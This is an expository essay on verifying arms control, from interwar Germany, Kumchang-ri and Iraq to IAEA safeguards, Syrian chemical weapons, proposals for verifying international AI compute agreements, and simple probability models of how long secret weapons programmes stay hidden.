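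Germany's military dealings with Moscow became public in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on them and the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament. The German government fell the next day. About six weeks later the Allied inspectors left Germany for good, although they had documented many violations of the treaty. Britain and France had the evidence but chose not to act on it, because they wanted reconciliation and forcing Germany to comply might have meant sending in more troops.

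Broadly, Germany hid its air force while it was weak and exaggerated its strength afterwards. In March 1935 Hitler falsely told British ministers that the German air force had already caught up with Britain's. Barton Whaley, the leading scholar of this deception, divided the interwar years into three phases, each with its own German aims and methods. Gordon (2018), in *Long-Term Deception*, accepts these phases as history but warns intelligence analysts against studying each one separately. He thinks a British analyst in 1938 would have been unwise to look back only as far as Hitler's rise to power. This advice would be hard to follow for a thirty-year programme, because few analysts stay on one subject that long.

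North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme. In 1998 American intelligence wrongly suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri was for a secret nuclear plant. North Korean officials said the site was for storing food, and wanted $300 million to let Americans see it. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that they settled for food aid instead, and that North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food, also worth about $300 million. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States insisted that this aid was purely humanitarian, and also offered a pilot project for growing potatoes.

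Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reports that fourteen Americans visited the North Korean site from 20 to 22 May 1999. They found a large, empty tunnel complex. The digging was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

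Visiting experts found empty tunnels at a suspected nuclear site in North Korea and judged them unsuitable, in their existing form, for a plutonium reactor. Analysts had probably seen a big hole and guessed wrongly what it was for. The emptiness alone does not quite prove them wrong, because a State Department spokesman says in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect to see nuclear equipment. Critics added that North Korea could still convert the tunnels later.

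The Iraq estimate had much worse consequences. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was "continuing, and in some areas expanding" its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004). The United States invaded five months later. David Kay, who led the search for the weapons, found that the estimate was right about the missiles but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had ended in 1991.

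An American commission later found that the analysts had reversed the burden of proof, according to the journalist Gareth Porter's summary. Because Iraq had deceived the world about its nuclear programme before 1991, they assumed by default that it had active programmes. They said that only specific information from a well-placed and reliable human source would have changed their minds. In terms of the rule for updating odds, they started with very high odds and accepted almost no evidence that could lower them.

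The same commission found a clear case of observers creating noise themselves. Satellites had been photographing suspected chemical sites in Iraq more often, so more lorries and unexplained activity appeared in the files. Analysts wrongly concluded that the number of sites had grown in 2002. Any state that grows suspicious of a rival's drone factories and watches them more closely would face the same problem.

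Iraq also contributed to the error. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* suggests that its leaders were deliberately vague about their weapons to deter Iran, and that their vagueness probably influenced the American analysts.

### How often estimates are wrong

Single cases cannot show which error is more common, and scholars who have counted disagree. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published the best-known article on American errors in 2014. An earlier conference paper with nearly the same title, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examines 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right, mainly because existing policy biased the analysis. *Weapons grade*, a magazine profile by Koch, reports figures Montgomery gave in 2010 for 16 countries, from Germany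 in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. By his count, the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and reached nearly the opposite result. He writes in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. Nicholas Miller's result in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) lies in between. He examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and found that close to 80% of the testable judgements were correct. The assessments were very inaccurate in the late 1950s and improved in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures.

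Scholars may disagree partly because some count countries and others count estimates. Suppose a service writes ten estimates about each of 16 countries, and its only errors are one exaggerated estimate for each of nine countries. It has overestimated more than half of the countries, but 151 of its 160 estimates, or 94%, are correct. This difference in counting does not explain why one side finds mostly overestimates and the other mostly underestimates. Those findings probably depend on the period studied and on whether scholars check estimates of a country's intentions, its equipment or the date of its first bomb.

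Later evidence can also change which estimates should be counted as correct. Koch's profile describes Montgomery's doubts about the American claim, from the early 2000s, that North Korea had a serious uranium-enrichment programme. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall with 2,000 centrifuges. The claim had looked like a false alarm but was at least partly true, though it may have exaggerated how far the work had got in 2002.

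Underestimates of large, determined states are easy to find. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes American guesses, made at the end of the Second World War, about when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb. The intelligence agencies thought 1953 most likely, the head of the Manhattan Project said 20 years, and President Truman thought "never". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the commander of American nuclear forces said in 2025 that China had outpaced every estimate of its nuclear growth.

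Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex nuclear programmes, and for those that also produced energy. Estimates were less accurate for programmes that imported a lot as well, although imports ought to leave a trail. British and American intelligence watched Pakistan's A. Q. Khan buy nuclear equipment abroad and still underestimated his country's progress. Both findings bear directly on a drone programme hidden inside a civilian industry.

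### Known but not announced

Pakistan also shows that governments may not act even when their intelligence agencies know a great deal. In a project led by Sokolski, more than 50 officials and scholars reviewed eight cases of nuclear and missile proliferation and concluded that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act effectively. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well, but in the 1980s policymakers needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. From 1985 American law allowed most aid only if the president certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, and presidents did so until 1990.

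Agencies also keep quiet to protect their sources, and Sokolski notes that this made it harder to discuss Khan's activities publicly. They are also reluctant to push a government towards a policy. But governments acted quickly on early signs from South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, largely because the politics of the time favoured action.

A secret programme that seems to have gone unnoticed may have been discovered by an intelligence service that didn't announce it, as happened for years with Crypto AG. Histories based on public discoveries will therefore make secrets seem to have lasted longer than they did. But a service that knew nothing would be just as silent, and outsiders often have to wait decades for the archives to open before they can find out which was true.

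### Judging a rival's AI

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* cautions that what the agencies knew is classified. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. So either the agencies missed a company that was publishing its work, or the warning didn't reach senior officials.

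Outsiders usually compare countries by their public models. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. This comparison leaves out unreleased models. Carlos Perez, a security analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says China operates models that are not public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. The American intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). This ranking does not show how many months of warning a government would have.

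Some proposals for keeping the peace depend on such warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile. Since every state expects this, none should try. But this works only if the rivals see the project in time and recognise what it is.

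In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence services can track a rival's progress in AI. He argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide because a better algorithm may matter more, as DeepSeek's efficient model suggested. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and the work goes on in many laboratories at once. Spying to check a project's progress also looks much like spying to steal it. He imagines a case in which the United States notices China stockpiling chips and sabotages what was only a national cloud-computing service.

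Some arithmetic shows why such a mistake could be deliberate policy. Let *P* be the chance that a suspicion is correct, *B* the harm that a justified attack would prevent, and *C* the harm that a mistaken one would cause. On these terms alone, attacking pays when

*P* × *B* > (1 − *P*) × *C*.

If a single source has flagged a building, *P* is 0.9% and *B* has to be about 105 times as large as *C*. That would rule out an attack over almost any ordinary weapon. But a government that expects to lose its independence if a rival gets superintelligence first might accept that ratio, and 99 in 100 of the sites it attacked would then be innocent.

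Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want states to reduce the danger by discussing their limits, using mild sabotage before severe sabotage, and agreeing on ways to verify what the other side is doing. They propose setting one limit at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. They say most projections place superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to respond.

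They are right that the danger does not start with their proposal, but a rival that can see a data centre still cannot tell whether the work there has crossed the limit they propose. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute in California, calls the proposal's limits unclear and impossible to monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a dangerous capability needs only a little further training of an existing model and rivals get almost no warning. It also notes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to look in.

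States can also prepare for a rival's AI, whether a superintelligence or the software of a drone force, which reduces their need for certainty. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains less from attacking it or getting ahead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. In the calculation above, resilience makes *B* smaller. If *B* were no larger than *C*, an attack would be worthwhile only when the suspicion was more likely to be right than wrong. With the error rates in the table, even two sources would not quite be enough to show that.

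## What inspectors can verify

A government that suspects a site but is not sure can ask to inspect it. In a three-day visit to Kumchang-ri, the Americans learned what they could not learn from satellites. But they already knew which mountain to visit, and North Korea had agreed to let them in. Inspectors are good at checking declared sites but much worse at finding undeclared ones.

### Checking a list and searching for what is missing

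At a declared site, inspectors compare what is there with what the state has reported, and they don't have to check everything. Suppose a store holds *N* sealed containers, and a state that wanted to divert a useful amount of material would have to tamper with *d* of them. If inspectors open *n* containers at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. To bring that chance down to β, they need to open

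*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*)).

If 50 of 1,000 containers have been altered, inspectors who check 45 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 50. Similarly, if a state has secretly removed 500 chips from a declared data centre that should hold 10,000, checking 46 random slots gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one empty.

Random checks work here because cheating on a useful scale affects many items. With a single hidden site there is only one item to find. If the site is equally likely to be any of *N* candidates, *n* random visits find it with probability *n*/*N*. Twenty visits among 1,000 candidates give a 2% chance, and a 90% chance would take 900 visits. Inspectors also have to recognise the site once they are there. If they do so with probability *r*, the chance of discovery falls to

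*r* × *n*/*N*.

At Dimona *r* was close to zero, since American scientists walked around above the reprocessing plant on eight visits without finding it.

Inspectors' chance of visiting the right site rises only in proportion to the number of visits, but a good lead can multiply it. Suppose intelligence services list 50 suspect sites, with a 60% chance that the right one is among them. Twenty visits to sites on that list would have a 0.6 × 20/50 = 24% chance of reaching it. Inspectors choosing at random from all 1,000 candidate sites would need 240 visits for the same chance.

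| Visits | How inspectors choose | Chance of reaching the hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At random among 1,000 sites | 2% |
| 100 | At random among 1,000 sites | 10% |
| 20 | At random from a list of 50 suspects, 60% likely to include it | 24% |
| 1 | The building an insider named, if the insider is right half the time | 50% |

The difference also affects deterrence. In the earlier toy calculation for secret arming, a 2% chance of discovery deters a state only if its loss from being caught would be more than 49 times what it hopes to gain. At 24%, a loss of a little over three times the gain is enough.

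A lead can also raise *r*, because inspectors who have one know what they are looking at. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, Pasechnik, who had worked in the programme, had already described it to their governments. The hosts said the fermenters and test chambers were for vaccine research, but the experts left convinced that the Soviet Union was making weapons.

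### How nuclear inspection changed after Iraq

Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha had shown how much the IAEA could miss by checking only declared material. In August 1996, the agency's director general reported to member states in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* that assurance about undeclared activities had become increasingly important.

Some of the changes needed no new law. The agency began accepting satellite images and other intelligence from governments, and it began environmental sampling. Inspectors swipe surfaces during a visit and send the swipes to a laboratory, which looks for traces of undeclared material or work (Congressional Research Service, 2017). A uranium oxide particle one micrometre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms. About 80 million of those would be uranium-235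 in natural uranium, compared with about two billion in uranium enriched to 20%. A mass spectrometer can easily measure this difference.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Swipe samples from its laboratory at Yongbyon indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two places where it might have put the waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites, under a power it had never used in Iraq. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Samples and intelligence had together exposed a false declaration, but the inspectors never got into the two sites.

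Other measures required states to accept new duties. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that each state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. According to an IAEA overview, its main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

States have to report much more. They must declare their trade in equipment for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, their research on the fuel cycle even when it involves no nuclear material, and their general plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can compare these declarations with what other governments tell them. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American government analysis, such broad reporting should make the early stages of a weapons programme substantially harder to conceal, because a state has to keep a long series of statements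 consistent with each other and with its suppliers' records.

Inspectors can also go to more places. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the agency may ask for access to any location it specifies with at least 24 hours' notice, though the notice can be two hours for certain inspections at declared facilities. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha in the 1980s could have asked to see neighbouring buildings.

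The protocol is voluntary, and the assurance it provides takes years to build. At the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 states, while another 47 had only the older kind of agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), which reprints the agency's figures, shows that inspectors could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for only 75 of the 137. For 61 others, they could vouch for the declared material but were still evaluating whether there was anything else.

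### Traces that computing does not leave

Several of these measures would carry over to AI fairly well, but the most incriminating one would not.

| Nuclear measure | Nearest counterpart in computing | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing and counting declared material | Counting chips in declared data centres | Well for chips, badly for software, which can exist in any number of copies |
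| Reports of trade in sensitive equipment | Sales records for chips and chipmaking machines | Well, while few companies make them |
| Ten-year plans | Planned data centres and power connections | Well, but no treaty requires them |
| Access at short notice | The same | Inspectors see machines, not what the machines have done |
| Swipe samples | None | Not at all |

Chemical weapons, like uranium, leave traces for years. In August 2025, inspectors in Syria dug up corroded barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and the substance it breaks down into. Training software leaves no such residue on a chip or in a building, and though logs may survive, the owner controls them.

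Timing therefore matters much more in inspecting data centres than in inspecting nuclear sites. A nuclear inspector who arrives a year late may still find the evidence, but a data-centre inspector has to be there while the chips are running or have already left behind a device that both sides trust. People's memories are the main evidence that lasts, which is one reason proposals for verifying AI rely so much on interviews.

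### Iran and Syria

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol on 23 February 2021, according to an ABC 17 News timeline. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, so Iran's declaration had helped inspectors little.

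They have also lost track of material they once knew well. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and potentially enough for ten bombs. Inspectors would normally verify such a stock every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

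Western governments complained to the IAEA's board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors know a container still holds what they measured last time. If inspectors return and find less uranium than before, they will have to work out whether bombing buried it or somebody moved it. Such a gap would be worse for computing, because recounting the chips would not show what they had computed in the meantime.

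Syria is the reverse case, in which inspectors suspected for years that its declaration was false and then suddenly got access. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve-gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014.

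OPCW inspectors could tell that Syria's account of its chemical weapons was inconsistent, but for a decade they couldn't find the missing weapons. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems with the declaration that inspectors had raised since 2014, of which they had resolved seven.

After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened the sites. The OPCW had information about more than 100 locations besides the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20 places and interviewed former weapons experts, and it thought Syria might have been obliged to declare at least four of the places. That is roughly one in five, a much higher rate than random visits to Syrian warehouses would have produced. Later that month a team on the coast and in central Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs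 and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

Syria's representative at the UN said his government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. In early November its team identified what seemed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

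The search is far from finished, and the sites inspectors find are not always secure. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Still, most of the progress came within about a year and a half of the change of government. Before that, inspectors had lacked the cooperation of people who knew where to send them.

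### Gaps in other treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, not even about Syria. A state that requests one risks embarrassment if the site turns out to be innocent, may have to reveal how it got its information, and can expect the accused state to request an inspection in return.

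The rules also protect the host. It can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before letting them inside the perimeter, and it can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Logging off the computers hardly hinders the inspection of a chemical plant, because the evidence is in the pipes and the soil. Under the same rules, inspectors in a data centre would see only cabinets and cables.

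| Agreement | Declared sites | Undeclared sites | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty with Additional Protocol | Regular inspections | Access at 24 hours' notice | Iran does not apply the protocol |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Regular inspections | Challenge inspections | No state has ever requested one |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | None, only a complaint to the UN Security Council | Unchanged |
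| New START | Up to 18 inspections a year | None | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Inspectors could choose a missile at a declared base and count its warheads, but they had no right to visit a site that had never been declared. To monitor those sites, each country relied on its national technical means, such as satellites, and the other promised not to interfere with them. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty lapsed without a successor. The two countries with the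 most experience of inspecting each other have stopped, so an agreement on AI would have to start with inspectors and officials who are out of practice.

### Proposals for AI

Several research groups have proposed ways for states to verify an agreement on AI. The four proposals below deal mainly with large amounts of computing, because the groups are mainly worried about frontier models rather than drones.

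Baker and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the problem into checking that declared uses of chips are what their owner claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use may involve a known data centre or a hidden one. They propose six layers, each meant to provide an assurance of its own:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do
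- taps on the cables between chips, to compare the traffic with the declared work
- sensors for things like power use, to check that the declared work adds up to the total
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

A tap or sensor monitors only the chips it is attached to, so the layers based on people seem the most useful for finding an undeclared data centre. They are also the closest to ready, since interviews need no new technology. But Baker and his colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. The layers based on hardware need a lot of research and testing before they could withstand a determined state.

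Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and better methods of spreading a training run over several sites will make any single building less important. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

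Later, inspectors could verify a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers at known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. This would spare inspectors many visits, but it works only if each chip's identifying key stays secret, and a major state may be able to obtain the keys from today's chips.

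Chip tracking is weakest at the first count, because inspectors can follow only the chips they know about. Roughly a million might remain unaccounted for even after much more work on Epoch AI's figures. A state that set chips aside before an agreement would start with a hidden stock, although those chips would become obsolete. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and his colleagues are less hopeful. The histories of Biopreparat and Dimona partly support both views, since insiders came forward, but only after many years.

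Both proposals use compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its known tasks explain nearly all its chips' working hours. The margin has to be very small. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 95% of them, 360,000 are left. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, that is

360,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations.

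The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 operations and ban any above 10^24. The unexplained 5% is 50 times the threshold for approval and monitoring, and half the threshold for a ban.

The draft treaty is the strictest of the proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate chips by combining intelligence, supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At the same speed as above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so the limit would make a forbidden training run very slow. Even 100 H100-equivalents leave nothing distinctive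 outside a building, so enforcing the limit would depend on records and informants rather than on looking at buildings.

Scher and his co-authors thought in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but that the political will did not exist. They also warned that delay would make the task harder as chips spread and algorithms improved, and both trends have continued since.

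In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) assume that rival states will try hard to cheat, but conclude that states could still verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. They put more weight on equipment that both sides would inspect and install in known data centres. Finding hidden data centres would depend on chip records and intelligence.

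| Proposal | What it relies on for undeclared sites | What it assumes | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, later the chips themselves | Violations need thousands of chips for months | Staff-based layers with little preparation, hardware after much research |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | A nearly complete first count, little smuggling | Physical inspections at once, most other methods after years |
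| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Intelligence, supply records, challenge inspections and informants together | The United States and China both want a halt | In principle at once, but no government has proposed it |
| Harack and colleagues | Chip records and intelligence | States cooperate over equipment in known data centres | After engineers have built and tested the equipment |

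None of these thresholds would affect the software of a simple drone. The small recognition network described earlier needs about nine billion operations for each picture, and about three times as many when it is learning. Showing it 100,000 pictures 300 times would take

27 × 10^9 × 100,000 × 300 ≈ 8 × 10^17 operations,

about a twelve-thousandth of the draft treaty's lower threshold. In theory one H100 could do this in about half an hour. An agreement that worked perfectly for frontier models would limit how clever a state's drones could become, but not whether they could fly and aim by themselves. Checks on the drones themselves, such as sealed records of who gave the order, would have to cover that.

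### What inspection gives away

Suppose all the equipment worked. States might still refuse to let inspectors in, for a reason that Coe and Vaynman (2020) set out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying. But the same transparency can show a rival where weapons are, how they work and how to destroy them. If *A* is the least transparency that would reassure the rival, and *S* is the most that the inspected state can allow without endangering itself, an agreement is possible only when

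*A* ≤ *S*.

Coe and Vaynman find that this problem undermined arms control in three very different settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that a state may refuse inspectors even when it is hiding nothing that the agreement forbids.

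Iraq had good reason for this fear. In early 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days, targeting the units that guarded Saddam Hussein as well as suspected weapons sites.

Iran made a similar complaint in November 2026. It refused to discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, and it asked the IAEA to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" information about them. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A country with a secret enrichment plant would make the same complaint, so it is poor evidence either way. But if Iran told inspectors where the Isfahan plant is and the location leaked, somebody might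 well bomb it.

AI looks like a hard case for Coe and Vaynman's theory. An inspector who could read everything on a data centre's chips would see the models, the training data and perhaps the military plans of its customers. Engineers have answered with designs that let inspectors learn whether a rule was broken and almost nothing else. For a declared training run, one such design would work roughly like this:

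1. The owner saves regular snapshots of the model, and gives the inspectors a hash (a digital seal) of each snapshot and of the code and data.
2. The inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random.
3. A small group of computers that both sides have examined, and that neither can secretly read from, repeats those stretches.
4. It reports only whether the results match the hashes and whether the run obeyed the rules.

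Inspectors can keep the work manageable by choosing which stretches to repeat at random. If 5% of the stretches were false, repeating 45 of them would have a 90% chance (1 − 0.95^45) of exposing at least one false stretch. Nuclear inspectors have long used simpler versions of the idea. Under New START, the host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

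In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such designs reduce how much a state must reveal to be believed. They depend on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", because each government will suspect the other of tampering with them. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a comparable device, which would measure a warhead's plutonium and show inspectors only a pass or a fail, but no treaty has used it.

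Hashes also do little for a state that needs to keep a site's location secret. An inspector who visits a drone depot learns where it is and roughly how many drones it holds, which is most of what an attacker would want to know. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a partial solution, designed for nuclear weapons, in which a state would hand over a complete, sealed list of its sites and open the entries one at a time as trust grew.

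A sealed list of drone depots would let a rival check whether a depot it had found was declared, though it would not help the rival find depots. If the rival's satellites photographed an unfamiliar depot, it could ask the state to open the entry for that site. Opening the entry would show that the state had declared the depot before anyone found it, without revealing the others. If the state could not produce an entry, it would have to explain an undeclared site.

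## How the chance of discovery builds up over decades

A state that keeps a depot off every list may get through one year easily and still fail over thirty, because each year brings new staff, new purchases and more satellite passes. Let *h* be the detection hazard, the chance of discovery in any one year. If *h* never changes, the chance of keeping the secret for *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Hazard per year | Still secret after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
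|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 2.3% | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

A hazard of 5% a year leaves only about one programme in five undiscovered after 30 years. For an even chance of lasting that long, a state has to keep the hazard at about 2.3%. It may need a much lower hazard than that. In the earlier example of secret arming, the total chance of discovery had to stay below one in five, which over 30 years requires a hazard below 0.74%.

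### When the hazard changes

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) gives reasons to expect the yearly chance of discovery to change unevenly. It compares an index of how well a secret nuclear programme can hide with an index of how well others can detect it. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, because most experts think detection has the advantage today. Concealment then improves smoothly along an S-shaped curve, since companies keep improving AI models, 3D printers and simulation software for commercial reasons. Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to pay for new tools after a crisis. Cold War fears led to CORONA, an early American spy satellite programme, and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network led to better analysis of trade data. The index values are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog do not offer the model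 as a forecast.

If the yearly chance of discovery starts at 5% and falls by a tenth of its value each year as the state gets better at hiding, the programme has a 62% chance of staying hidden for 30 years, compared with 21% if the yearly chance stays at 5%. The chance that nobody ever finds it is 60%, because the later risks add little to the total. If a crisis after 15 years pushes the yearly chance back up to 5%, and it then declines as before, the chance of staying hidden for 30 years is 45%.

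Allison and Herzog expect that a state might respond to a sudden improvement in detection by pausing its programme, cutting it back or rushing to finish it. A rival that announces a powerful new sensor could therefore hasten the build-up it hoped to prevent.

Outsiders rarely know a programme's yearly chance of discovery, or hazard, and this uncertainty also makes long secrets more likely. Suppose half of all programmes have a hazard of 1% and the other half 9%. The average is 5%, but 40% of the programmes stay secret for 30 years, compared with 21% if every programme had a 5% hazard. The share is higher because most of the well-hidden programmes survive. After 20 years, they make up 84% of the remaining secrets, and the average hazard has fallen to 2.3%. A rival that has found nothing for 20 years therefore has no reason to think a discovery is overdue.

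### Several sources and their shared blind spots

A programme can come to light in several ways in the same year. If the sources are independent, their hazards combine as

*h* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…

At Grimes's preferred leak rate, a staff of 5,000 has about a 2% chance each year of exposing the programme. Suppose satellites add 1.5%, purchase records 1% and hacking 0.5% (these three figures are invented for the example). The combined chance of discovery is then 4.9% a year, which gives the programme a 22% chance of staying secret for 30 years. If the state could eliminate staff leaks, the yearly chance of discovery would fall to 3% and the chance of staying secret for 30 years would rise to 40%.

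Koopmanschap and Barten also expect independent methods to find more data centres together than any one would alone. But satellite photographs, thermal images and electricity records all work best on large sites, so splitting 100,000 chips among a hundred buildings would weaken all three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers and checks on who holds each chip could still work against small clusters. It also suggests checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, much as nuclear inspectors check the design of plants.

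Some blind spots affect every source. Rivals may trust the state too much to spy on it, or may all be looking for the wrong kind of machine. If *b* is the chance of such a blind spot lasting throughout, the chance of keeping the secret becomes

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Years, with *h* = 5% | No shared blind spot | *b* = 10% | *b* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 72% |
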